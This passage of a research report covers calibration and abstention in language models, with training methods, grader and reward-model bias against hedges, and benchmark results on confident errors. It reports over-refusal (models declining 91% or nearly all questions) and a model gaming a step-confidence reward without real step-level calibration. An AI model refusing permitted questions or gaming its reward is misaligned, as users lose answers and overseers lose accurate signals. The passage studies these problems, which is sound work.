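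On HotpotQA, the model rewarded only for right answers has an ECE equal to its error rate and an AUROC of 0.50, as it would if it claimed near-certainty every time. It wasn't trained to state a confidence, and the researchers asked for one only after it had finished its answer. But this lack of training doesn't explain most of the gap in ECE between it and RLCR. Asking the model to analyse its uncertainty first only lowered its ECE to 0.34, while RLCR reached 0.09 even without the analysis.

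Much of RLCR's improvement comes from giving lower confidence scores overall. A model that gave every HotpotQA answer a confidence of 62%, and was right 62% of the time, would have a Brier score of about 0.24. RLCR scored 0.21, compared with 0.37 for the model rewarded only for right answers. RLCR's confidence scores therefore distinguished right answers from wrong ones, but only moderately well.

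Wu and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned model Qwen3 4B on about 17,000 maths problems. They tested it on competition problems from AIME 2024, the 100 harder problems in BeyondAIME, and SimpleQA. They measured calibration with a smoothed version of ECE.

| Test | Accuracy, untrained | Accuracy, right answers only | Accuracy, Brier reward | Error in calibration, untrained | Error in calibration, right answers only | Error in calibration, Brier reward |
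|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 59.0% | 70.5% | 75.5% | 0.330 | 0.223 | 0.032 |
| BeyondAIME | 29.1% | 36.1% | 39.5% | 0.632 | 0.560 | 0.177 |
| SimpleQA (unfamiliar) | 6.2% | not reported | 5.8% | 0.821 | not reported | 0.459 |

This model lost no accuracy in maths and may have gained some, though its 5-point lead on AIME 2024 could be chance because the test has only 30 problems.

Training also produced a second network, the critic, which learns to predict the reward. Taking the confidence estimate from the critic instead of asking the model gave an even lower calibration error on BeyondAIME, at 0.061. On SimpleQA, the critic's error was 0.665, much worse than the error of the model's stated percentages.

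### Does accuracy survive in other hands?

Lee and Lee (2026) reran RLCR on three models as a baseline for their own method, *RL-ARC*. They trained the models on maths and tested them on six maths sets and six unfamiliar ones. Each cell shows the result with a reward for right answers only, then the result with RLCR.

| Model | Accuracy, maths | ECE, maths | Accuracy, unfamiliar | ECE, unfamiliar |
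|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56.9% → 54.8% | 0.40 → 0.22 | 47.6% → 46.0% | 0.50 → 0.20 |
| Qwen3 8B | 66.6% → 66.0% | 0.32 → 0.16 | 47.2% → 51.0% | 0.48 → 0.22 |
| Llama 8B, distilled from DeepSeek R1 | 59.5% → 52.1% | 0.35 → 0.29 | 40.5% → 42.1% | 0.53 → 0.28 |

RLCR improved calibration everywhere, but the Llama model's maths score fell by 7.4 points. Qwen2.5's 2-point drop could be noise, because three of the six maths tests have only 30 or 40 problems each. Researchers may also tune their own method more carefully than a baseline.

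The formula suggests one reason for a real loss. Under ordinary training, raising an answer's chance of being right from 10% to 20% adds 0.10 to the expected reward. Under RLCR, it adds only $0.2^2-0.1^2=0.03$, while raising the chance from 80% to 90% adds 0.17. The reward for improving is therefore smaller on hard problems than on easy ones. The three models fit this pattern. Llama started with the lowest maths accuracy (33%) and lost the most, while Qwen3 started with the highest (56%) and lost the least. Three models are too few to establish the cause, though, and Wu and colleagues' model did well on hard problems. A simple test would be to give two points for a right answer instead of one. The expected reward would become $p+p^2$, which restores the incentive on hard problems, and reporting confidence honestly would still earn the highest expected reward.

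In Lee and Lee's own method, the model also reports how confident it is in its reasoning. After a wrong answer, the method penalises confidence in both the reasoning and the answer. After a right answer, it penalises any difference between the two confidence levels. The method recovered most of the lost accuracy in maths, reaching 56.5% for Qwen2.5 and 56.7% for Llama, and ECE fell further on every average they report for these models.

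Researchers can also make uncertainty part of supervised training. *Enhancing Trust in Large Language Models via Uncertainty-Calibrated Fine-tuning* (ICLR 2026) changes the loss for predicting text to encourage calibrated uncertainty. The paper reports better calibration than standard fine-tuning on several sets of free-form questions, and better detection of hallucinations and of prompts outside the model's domain.

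### Telling the model what a mistake costs

Wu and colleagues first tried a more literal version of the penalty rule. They put a random threshold in each training prompt, told the model the matching penalty for a mistake, and scored its answers by that rule. The model learned to refuse more often but did not adjust to the threshold. It refused too much even when mistakes carried no penalty, and its accuracy was often lower than with ordinary training. In the version that worked, the model gave only a percentage, and the surrounding system compared it with the threshold.

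In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested what a prompt can achieve without any training. Their prompt offers 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know", so the model should answer only when it is more than 70% confident. The prompt also asks the model to state its confidence and lists five principles, such as making no assumptions without evidence. Whenever the model abstained, the researchers asked for its best guess, which showed how many right answers it had withheld.

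The table shows results per 100 questions from PopQA, calculated from the reported coverage and error rates.

| Model | Plain question: right | Plain question: wrong | Told to say "I don't know" if unsure: right | Told to say "I don't know" if unsure: wrong | I-CALM: right | I-CALM: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 45 | 52 | 23 | 6 | 36 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56 | 44 | 48 | 23 | 48 | 23 |
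| Llama 3 8B | 31 | 66 | 0 | 0 | 22 | 23 |

I-CALM removed about half to two thirds of the wrong answers, but it also removed 8 to 9 right answers per hundred questions. For GPT-5 mini, withholding the answers with the lowest stated confidence worked slightly better. With the same share of questions answered, 32% of the answers were wrong, compared with 36% under I-CALM.

The models didn't follow the payoffs closely. Answers above a 70% threshold should be right more than 70% of the time, but the three models were right 65%, 68% and 49% of the time. In another test, which seems to have left out the five principles, Zong and colleagues raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100. At the higher penalty, GPT-5 mini should have answered only when it was more than 99% sure, but about 42% of its answers were wrong under either penalty. The model responded much more to a larger reward for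 abstaining.

GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the questions when it was asked for a confidence score, but only 25% when it wasn't. Without the request, its refusals also distinguished less well between questions it would have got wrong and those it would have got right.

### Refusing too much and repeating a few numbers

Models can easily learn to abstain from almost everything. Llama 3 8B answered only 0.2% of PopQA questions when prompted to say "I don't know" if unsure. Wei and colleagues saw a similar failure after supervised training with "I don't know" as the target answer for questions beyond the model's knowledge. On the school maths test GSM8K, that model refused 91% of the problems and solved 2%, down from 83% before this training. The model trained with the three-level reward solved 85% and refused 3%.

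The three-level reward can also fail if the grader is poor. When Wei and colleagues graded answers with a simple rule instead of a language model, the trained model abstained on about 96% of CRAG questions and got essentially none right. This is plausibly because the rule rejected right answers that were worded differently from the reference. If 80% of a model's answers are right but the grader rejects 40% of the right ones, only 48% of its answers earn credit, so abstaining earns a higher average reward.

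*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes how the confidences of uncalibrated base models cluster on a few points of the scale. This can limit training, because reinforcement learning can only reinforce numbers that the model already produces. Suppose a model's answers to some type of question are right 40% of the time, but it only ever states 90% or 100% confidence. The RLCR reward averages −0.09 for 90% and −0.20 for 100%, so training favours 90%. Stating 40% would average 0.16, but the model never produces that number. Similarly, a model can't learn to abstain if none of its sampled replies abstain.

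A model can also satisfy the reward without meeting its purpose. Wu and colleagues asked for a confidence in every step of a maths solution, but could reward only the final answer. One version multiplied the steps' confidences to get the overall confidence. A model that rates each of ten steps at 80% then has an overall confidence of 11%, which is suitably low for a wrong answer, even though every step has a fairly high confidence. Another version used the lowest step's confidence instead, so the model had to mark at least one step as doubtful to report low overall confidence. This reduced the calibration error for individual steps from 0.311 to 0.258.

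### What a model learns about its own knowledge

Wu and colleagues describe calibration as a skill that transfers to new subjects, because their maths model's calibration error on SimpleQA was about the same as that of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model. But both errors were large, at about 0.45. If the maths model withheld every answer with a stated confidence below 50%, it would correctly decide whether to answer on only 54% of the questions. It was right on just 5.8%, so at least 40% of all its replies must have been wrong answers with a stated confidence of 50% or more. Before training, that share was about 80% or higher. Training on maths was useful because it roughly halved the share of confident errors, but they still far outnumbered right answers.

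Lee and Lee found a similar limit. RLCR cut Qwen2.5's ECE on unfamiliar questions from 0.50 to 0.20, but the model's AUROC there was only 0.54, barely above chance. It had learned to express less confidence in general, but its confidence barely distinguished correct answers from wrong ones. The other two models did better, with AUROCs of 0.64 and 0.66.

In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten small open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how much probability they would give to the right option. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the researchers tested each model on topics left out of its training. The correlation between the models' stated confidence and this probability rose from 0.04 before training to 0.73 afterwards.

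They then compared the predictions with consistency, which they defined by how concentrated the model's probabilities are, whichever option they favour. Suppose a model gives 97% probability to one wrong option and 1% to each of the other three. Its probability of being right is 0.01, but its consistency is about 0.88, so a prediction that followed consistency would be far too high.

| Qwen3.5 9B, trained and tested on | Correlation of predictions with accuracy | Correlation of predictions with consistency |
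|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Arithmetic | 0.99 | 0.84 |

The left-out arithmetic questions closely resembled the training questions, while the left-out medical topics, such as ophthalmology, did not. Models trained on arithmetic also switched to tracking consistency when tested on science or medicine. Across 38,581 test questions, the further a question was from the training data, the more closely predictions tracked consistency instead of accuracy. In medicine, Qwen3.5 9B strongly overestimated its chances of being right on questions where it consistently chose a wrong option.

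A likely explanation is that a model can detect its own consistency on any question, but can learn where it tends to be wrong only from examples. Yax and colleagues found that the models learned to track consistency early in training and accuracy later. Consistency is a reasonable guide to accuracy when a model's confident answers are usually right, but it fails on the confident errors that are common in tuned models.

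Unlike in RLCR, the models in this experiment answered without reasoning, and a small added component produced the predictions instead of the model writing a percentage. The training also left that copy of the model unable to answer questions. So reasoning about uncertainty may still help a model find errors that it makes consistently. To test this, researchers could give an RLCR model unfamiliar questions on which it repeatedly gives the same wrong answer, and check whether its stated confidence is lower than on questions it repeatedly gets right.

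## Audits of benchmarks, graders and reward models

Developers usually judge a factuality intervention by benchmark scores, which depend on rules about what counts as a good reply. If the rules score hedged and unhedged answers alike and give no credit for abstaining, an intervention that only makes a model more assertive can appear to improve factuality. The same bias can enter training when a grader or reward model scores the model's replies.

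### Credit for "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues (2025) checked how ten influential benchmarks score the reply "I don't know" and found that nine give it no credit, which makes guessing the better strategy. Eight of the ten came from HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, two leaderboards that collect existing tests. The other two were SWE-bench, a programming test, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions.

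The exception is WildBench, where a language model grades replies to real users' requests from 1 to 10. Its rubric gives 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with flaws such as hallucinations. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score below a partly hallucinated answer. Kalai and colleagues inferred this from the rubric and didn't test it.

The count dates from June 2025 and covers only the most visible tests. Some of these, such as SWE-bench, don't test factual recall. HELM's less prominent tests include questions where the correct answer is that it can't be determined. But the pattern seems to have lasted. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* examined four benchmarks in September 2026 and found none that rewards abstaining. AA-Omniscience, a newer test that penalises wrong answers, is an exception.

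Humanity's Last Exam reports a calibration error next to each model's accuracy. This error was above 70% for most models in 2025, but accuracy remained the main score.

### How three factuality tests treat doubt

Tests designed to measure falsehoods pay more attention to refusals, but each handles them differently.

TruthfulQA counts a written answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a refusal passes, but a separate informativeness score penalises it. A hedged falsehood may pass or fail, depending on how the grader reads it. The multiple-choice version gives the model no way to refuse or hedge.

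SimpleQA sorts replies into correct, incorrect and not attempted. Its summary score, the F-score, is the harmonic mean of accuracy and attempt accuracy. If a model attempts $A$ of $N$ questions and gets $C$ right, this works out as

$$F = \frac{2C}{N+A}.$$

An extra answer with a chance $p$ of being right adds, on average, $2p$ to the numerator of the F-score and 1 to the denominator. This raises the score if $p$ is greater than $C/(N+A)$, which equals $F/2$. A model with an F-score of 40% therefore gains by guessing whenever its answer has more than a 20% chance of being right, and the threshold can never exceed 50%. The score penalises errors only lightly. Telling GPT-5-mini to make its best guess more than tripled its errors, but its F-score, calculated from the published rates, fell only from 23.4% to 22.0%.

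FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, splits a long answer into short claims and measures the share that Wikipedia supports. It averages only over the prompts that the model answers. Suppose a model writes equally long biographies of 60 famous people, with 90% of the claims supported, and 40 obscure people, with 40% supported. Its score is 70%. If it refuses to write about the obscure people, its score rises to 90%, even though its biographies of the famous people are no more accurate. The score should therefore be reported with the share of prompts answered.

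| Reply | TruthfulQA (written answers) | SimpleQA | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | truthful, uninformative | not attempted | left out of the average |
| Right answer with a hedge | truthful | correct | supported, if the hedge is ignored |
| Wrong answer with a hedge | depends on the grader | incorrect | unsupported, if the hedge is ignored |
| Wrong answer without a hedge | false | incorrect | unsupported |

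None of the three reliably distinguishes between the last two rows, so none can show whether an intervention has removed the hedges from a model's errors.

### Model graders and hedged answers

Language models now do much of the grading on open questions. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested whether hedges change their verdicts. The researchers used GPT-4o to add phrases such as "I'm not sure" to 2,000 responses by GPT-4 and Bing's chatbot, without changing the answers given. People had already marked these responses as right or wrong. Each grader saw the question, a reference answer and the response. In a second test, the grader chose between a right and a wrong response to an instruction.

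| Grader | Accepts GPT-4's right answers: plain | Accepts GPT-4's right answers: hedged | Picks the right response: both plain | Picks the right response: only the right one hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 93.3% | 88.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% | 92.9% | 86.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | 77.3% | 58.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 88.5% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 77.0% | 46.8% |

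Four of the five graders rejected more right answers when the answers were hedged, and all five were worse at picking the right response when it was the only one hedged. Wrong answers also did better without a hedge. Llama 3 8B rejected 87% of GPT-4's wrong answers when they were hedged, but only 47% of the same answers when they were not.

The size of the effect varies a lot. On the Bing chatbot's right answers, GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell by 6.6 points instead of 19. Some of the added phrases were also unusually strong. One begins "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", which a grader could mistake for a refusal.

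A bias like this can produce a false gain in accuracy. The model in the hundred-question example gets 70 answers right before the intervention, 16 of them with a hedge. If hedging lowers a grader's acceptance rate by 19 points, the grader wrongly rejects about 3 of these 16. If the drop is 47 points, it wrongly rejects 7 or 8. Deleting every hedge would then raise measured accuracy by 3 to 8 points without changing any answer.

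Human judges given the same task did not show this bias. They were right about 87.3% of the plain answers and 87.0% of the hedged ones. The test used only 100 answers, with three people judging each version, so it can't rule out a bias of a few percentage points.

These graders are all from 2024 or earlier, and there is little newer evidence on graders. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) includes examples of Llama models giving low marks to tentative answers in job interviews. Llama 3.1 8B gave a mark of 1 to a candidate who said "I try to take it constructively" about feedback. But the model's stated reason was a lack of detail, and "I try to" expresses effort more than doubt.

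### Reward models and the ratings behind them

A reward model learns from human ratings to score replies, and reinforcement learning then trains an assistant to write replies that score highly. A reward model's biases matter more than a benchmark grader's because they can change what the assistant writes.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) tested an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project on questions about capital cities. Each reply was the opening phrase of an answer, such as "I think it's". Plain phrases scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86.

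The researchers also searched the human ratings used to train this reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the texts that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. In direct comparisons, raters picked hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones. They also slightly preferred plain wording to emphatic wording.

The reward model's preference looks much stronger than the raters'. If its scores convert to preferences through the logistic function, as is usual, a gap of 5.89 points gives the plain phrase a 99.7% chance of being preferred. However, phrases without an answer are unusual inputs for a reward model, so this figure may exaggerate the bias. The ratings also don't show that raters disliked hedging itself, since hedged texts may have been worse in other ways. This could explain why human judges ignored hedges when asked only whether an answer was right.

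*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found a similar bias towards high numerical confidence scores. The researchers appended different confidence scores to identical replies, and the reward models consistently gave higher rewards to the versions with higher confidence scores, even for replies that the original data had marked as worse.

The best replication is *One Bias After Another*, in which Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found that the bias against hedged answers persists in much better reward models. They tested five models, four of them near the top of a current leaderboard and the fifth the OpenAssistant model from the 2024 study. They argue that a reward model that is competent at a task should rank hedged and unhedged answers in the same order as OpenAI's Model Spec, which places a hedged wrong answer above an unhedged wrong one. The hedge they added was "I'm not entirely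 sure, but I think the answer is". All five models significantly preferred unhedged wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. Hedging the right answer also reduced the models' accuracy at choosing it over wrong ones by an average of 22.6%.

Fein and colleagues could largely remove it. They averaged a reward model's final internal state over hedged answers and over the same answers without the hedge, and took the difference as a direction $\mathbf{p}$, scaled to length 1. They then subtracted the part of each new state $\mathbf{h}$ that lies along it:

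$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}.$$

After this change, every model preferred direct wording on questions where it had ranked the answers correctly and hedged wording on questions where it had not. Average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%.

A similar correction for stated confidence was less reliable. The researchers added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to each answer and measured the correlation between the level a model preferred and whether its chosen answer was right. At full strength, the correction raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for one model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for another, presumably because it also removed useful information.

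The study did not train an assistant on the biased or the corrected rewards, so its results show that the training signal favours unhedged errors, but not how many hedges an assistant would lose after training on it. Interventions that reward only correct answers, checked against a reference, avoid this bias if their grader ignores hedges.

### What hallucination research counts

Researchers often test factuality interventions on "hallucinations", so the meaning of that word affects what the results show. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, October 2026) audited all 91 papers on text models with "hallucination" in the title at five major conferences from 2021 to 2025.

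Only 35% of the papers defined a hallucination as a confident or plausible-sounding error. Another 40% defined it as any factual error, 21% as a departure from a source document, and 4% as an inconsistency within a reply. Most of the field's results therefore don't show whether a method reduced unhedged errors or hedged ones.

Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 said that hallucination should be distinguished from uncertainty, but only four said that their own work distinguished the two. The sample is small, and authors who care about definitions may have been more likely to reply.

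Kim and colleagues propose three labels for questions that a model gets wrong. They ask each question again in up to 30 paraphrases that add no hints, with several instructions and decoding settings, and look at all the replies together:

- A semantic illusion is an error that at least one version of the question corrects. The name comes from a psychology experiment in which people say that Moses took two of each animal on the ark, although they know it was Noah.
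- A confabulation is an error that persists in every version, without any sign of doubt.
- Expressed uncertainty means that no version gets a right answer, but at least one gets an "I don't know" or a hedged guess.

Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B were tested on questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA, first with instructions only to answer, and then with an added instruction that they could say "I don't know" if uncertain. The table shows the labels with ten paraphrases.

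| Label | Answer-only instructions | "I don't know" invited |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic illusion | 62% | 64% |
| Confabulation | 36% | 4% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 2% | 32% |

Persistent confident errors fell from 36% to 4% of wrong answers. The model can therefore be made to express doubt about many of the errors that look confident under an answer-only prompt. This is relevant to the base-model comparisons by Huang and colleagues, who also asked only for the name of the answer.

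The shift overstates how honest the model becomes, though, because a single admission of doubt is enough for the label. If a model said "I don't know" to one paraphrase in five, independently each time, ten paraphrases would produce at least one admission 89% of the time. The model could still answer most versions wrongly without admitting doubt, including the original question. The threshold for "semantic illusion" is similarly low. For a typical question with this label, Gemma was right on only 17% of the paraphrases and Llama on 13%, so some of the correct answers may be lucky guesses.

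The researchers then re-evaluated 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. Seven detectors used estimates of uncertainty. When the model was invited to say "I don't know", these detectors gave cases labelled as expressed uncertainty an average hallucination score of 0.57, compared with 0.42 for each of the other two labels. Without the invitation, expressed uncertainty also had the highest average, at 0.61. The detectors were best at flagging cases where the model could be prompted to express uncertainty, and readers need a detector least in those cases. The scores varied widely between methods, so the averages are only a rough guide.

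With the invitation, the detectors missed 50% of confabulations, 36% of semantic illusions and 31% of expressed uncertainty. Confabulations made up only 4% of the errors, so the overall miss rate weighted by label frequency is about 35%, well below the rate for confabulations.

Correction methods had a similar weakness. Those based on uncertainty fixed about 30% of the semantic illusions they flagged, but only 2 to 4% of the confabulations. Methods that used outside knowledge fixed about 20% of confabulations. A factuality intervention can therefore reduce the error rate by fixing mistakes that rephrasing might have fixed, while leaving the errors that are hardest to correct.

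The study covers two fairly small models and short questions answered without documents, so the percentages may not hold for larger models, long answers or systems with search. Testing more paraphrases could also change some labels from confabulation to semantic illusion, but the labels were reasonably stable after about ten paraphrases, which is few enough for routine use.

### The hundred questions, rescored

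Whether an intervention looks like a success can depend on the scoring rule. In a variant of the opening example, the model first abstains on 40 of the 100 questions instead of hedging on them, and answers the other 60 without hedging, 54 of them correctly. After the intervention, it answers all 100 without hedging and gets 76 right.

| Scoring rule | Before (40 abstentions) | After (no abstentions) |
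|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 54% | 76% |
| SimpleQA's F-score | 67.5% | 76% |
| Points, with a penalty of 1 per error | 48 | 52 |
| Points, with a penalty of 3 per error | 36 | 4 |
| Attempt accuracy | 90% | 76% |
| Truthfulness, if abstentions count as truthful | 94% | 76% |

The assertive model scores higher under the first three rules and lower under the last three. It gives 22 more right answers and 18 more wrong ones, so the two models tie when the penalty for each wrong answer is 22/18, or about 1.2 points. By the earlier formula, this penalty corresponds to a confidence threshold of 55%, which is also the share of the 40 extra answers that are right. The intervention is worthwhile for someone who accepts answers that are right 55% of the time, but not for someone who needs 75%.

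Turning the hedges into abstentions also discards the 16 correct answers that the original model hedged. None of these scores can measure how useful those answers were to a reader willing to check them.

### What an evaluation should report

An evaluation needs the same questions, prompt and grader before and after the intervention. Small changes in the prompt can have large effects. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that the way a prompt offers abstention can matter more than the stated penalty for errors. Researchers should therefore publish the exact prompt and scoring rule. They should also check that adding hedges to some answers and removing them from others doesn't change the grader's verdicts on correctness.

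The evaluation should then report these figures for both versions of the model:

- Right answers, wrong answers and abstentions per hundred questions. Accuracy alone can't show that a method replaced "I don't know" with false answers, as DoLa did on LLaMA-33B.
- Unmarked errors per hundred questions, along with the number of right answers that carry a hedge. The first figure shows whether mistakes have become harder to notice, and the second shows whether the model avoids unmarked errors simply by hedging everything. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers had no hedge. Hedges appeared on 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones, and separated the two with an AUROC of only 0.56.
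- Average confidence minus accuracy, ECE and AUROC, for a named measure of confidence. ECE alone shows neither the direction of the error nor whether confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones.
- The score at several penalties, such as 0, 1, 3 and 9. Different users can tolerate different error rates, and a single penalty can favour either model.
- Accuracy when the model must answer every question. This separates a change in knowledge from a change in willingness to answer. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) took questions on which models had chosen "Unknown" and removed that option. The models then got about 66% right, where guessing would give 50%. If they either knew an answer or guessed at random, they had known about a third of the answers they withheld.
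- For long answers, the number of right claims and how specific they are. Without these, a method can raise the share of correct claims by leaving things out or becoming vague.
- The share of unmarked errors that persist when the question is rephrased. Checking for consistency won't catch these errors, and most correction methods leave them in place.

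## What released models show about accuracy and abstention

Developers rarely publish full before-and-after tests of a single training method, but they and outside testers publish scores for each new model. Some of these scores count wrong answers and refusals separately, so they can show whether models that state fewer falsehoods also abstain less.

The opposite happened in one well-known case. In a post about their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues compared two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, using figures from the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI's report on the model's testing. The last two rows are calculated from the others.

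| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini (older) |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |
| Attempt accuracy | 46% | 24% |
| Wrong answers as a share of all replies that weren't right | 33% | 99% |

A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy would put o4-mini ahead of the newer model because it gave two more right answers per hundred questions, even though it also gave 49 more wrong ones.

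GPT-5-mini, the newer model from the theory section, and the older model probably have about the same knowledge, because they answered nearly the same share of questions correctly. GPT-5-mini therefore seems to make fewer errors mainly because it declines more questions.

### How AA-Omniscience counts hallucinations

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, introduced a test that allows this kind of comparison for many models. The first version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions, replaced it in October 2026. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna grades each reply as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted.

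The main result is the net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. This is equivalent to a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, or a confidence threshold of 50%, above which answering is expected to score better than abstaining.

The "hallucination rate" has a different denominator. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as

$$\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect}+\text{partial}+\text{not attempted}}.$$

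The rate divides the number of wrong answers by the number of replies that weren't right, instead of by all questions or all attempted answers. A rate of 50% means that when the model failed to give the right answer, it gave a wrong one half of the time, not that half of its answers are false. The number of wrong answers per hundred questions is the rate times the percentage of questions the model didn't answer correctly.

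This rate can rise even if a model gives no more wrong answers. Suppose a model gets 50 questions right and 10 wrong, and declines 40. Its rate is 10 out of the 50 questions it didn't answer correctly, or 20%. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it declined, it still gets 10 wrong, but its rate rises to 10 out of 30, or 33%.

A low rate doesn't require much knowledge either, since a model that refused every question would score 0%. Kalai and colleagues give a related example. When asked a question in Māori, a small model that knows no Māori can say so, while a model that knows some has to judge how much to trust its answer.

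None of AA-Omniscience's four grades records hedging, so the benchmark can show that a model replaced refusals with errors, but not whether the model hedged those errors.

### The leading models in October 2026

The table shows results on version 1.1 for four leading models, using figures from Artificial Analysis (2026) and the benchmark's own page. Some entries are calculated from the published accuracy, hallucination rate and net score, so they could be off by about a point. "Neither" combines refusals and partial answers.

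| Model | Right | Wrong | Neither | Hallucination rate | Net score | Score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% | 54 | 44 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% | 46 | 42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% | 48 | 13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69% | 46 | 2 |

GPT-6 Astra also had a hallucination rate of 50%. (These results are for Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, not for their successors, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.)

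In this group, the models that give fewer wrong answers abstain more. Fable 5.1 gave the most right answers and the most wrong ones, while Argon gave the fewest of both. Fable 5.1 and Argon have equal net scores but would suit different users. Carbon scores higher than Fable 5.1 when the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.6 points, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of about 36%. Argon scores higher than Carbon only when the penalty reaches about 4 points, which corresponds to users who want an answer only if it is at least 80% likely to be right.

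Argon's hallucination rate also depends heavily on the questions. It was 15% on the first version of the test, in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), and 4% on version 1.1 a month later, while its accuracy barely changed, from 50% to 48%. GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate hardly moved, from 51% to 50%. For version 1.1, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, added new ones and corrected some that were ambiguous or contained errors. The corrections may explain much of Argon's drop. If a reference answer is wrong, the test marks a right answer as a hallucination, and such cases make up a larger share of the recorded hallucinations for a model that makes few real errors.

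Artificial Analysis also feeds these results into its general ranking of models, the Intelligence Index, and here abstention earns a lot of credit. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the index, and one minus the hallucination rate counts for another 5%. With the figures above, Fable 5.1 earns $10 \times 0.68 + 5 \times \tfrac{10}{32} \approx 8.36$ index points. Changing one reply in every hundred would have these effects:

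| Change | New total | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong answer becomes a refusal | 8.52 | 0.16 |
| A wrong answer becomes a right one | 8.51 | 0.15 |
| A refusal becomes a right answer | 8.35 | −0.01 |

For a model with this profile, replacing a wrong answer with an admission of ignorance improves the score as much as replacing it with the right answer, and correctly answering a question it used to decline doesn't improve the score at all. This is almost the reverse of the accuracy-only scoring that Kalai and colleagues criticise. It also isn't ideal, because a user would much rather have the right answer than a refusal.

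### Successive models from the same developer

Comparing models from one developer removes some of the differences between companies. The first three rows below use the original 6,000 questions, and the last uses version 1.1. Most of the wrong and "neither" figures are calculated as before.

| Older → newer model | Right | Wrong | Neither | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol → GPT-6 Astra | 59 → 63 | 38 → 19 | 3 → 18 | 92% → 51% |
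| Gemini 3.1 Pro → Gemini 4 Argon | 55 → 50 | 22 → 8 | 23 → 42 | 49% → 15% |
| Claude Fable 5 → Fable 5.1 | 65 → 67 | 22 → 24 | 13 → 9 | 64% → 73% |
| Gemini 4 Argon → Gemini 4 Carbon | 48 → 58 | 2 → 5 | 50 → 37 | 4% → 11% |

The change from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra is the best evidence here that accuracy and abstention can improve together. Artificial Analysis (2026) notes that Astra has a lower hallucination rate than Sol but is no less accurate. Astra declined to answer far more often and gave half as many wrong answers, yet it gave 4 more right answers per hundred questions.

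Argon appears to have become more cautious. It gave 14 fewer wrong answers than Gemini 3.1 Pro but also 5 fewer right ones. That is a good trade unless wrong answers do very little harm, but it is not evidence that Argon has more factual knowledge.

The other two rows at least partly fit the worry behind this report. Fable 5.1 gave about 1.8 more right answers per hundred questions than Fable 5, but also about 1.8 more wrong ones. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it attempted 93.4% of the questions and that its net score was level with Fable 5's. A developer who looked only at accuracy would see an improvement, even though a user who dislikes errors would be slightly worse off.

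These differences are small, though. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Fable 5 a net score of 40, but the model's accuracy and hallucination rate in the September report imply about 43. If one model's score can move three points between reports, a two-point difference between models may not mean much.

Carbon also answers more questions than Argon and gets more wrong, but the tradeoff is much better. It gave 10 more right answers and between 2 and 3 more wrong ones, so about 80% of the net increase in answers was right. Although its hallucination rate nearly tripled, anyone who accepts answers that are 80% likely to be right should prefer Carbon.

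The developers have moved in different directions over time. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's lead to low hallucination rates, and OpenAI's and xAI's positions mainly to higher accuracy. By late 2026, Anthropic's models had the highest accuracy and answered nearly every question. The Decoder likewise reported that Claude Opus 5 answered more often when uncertain than Opus 4.8 did, although its benchmark score rose by 7 points.

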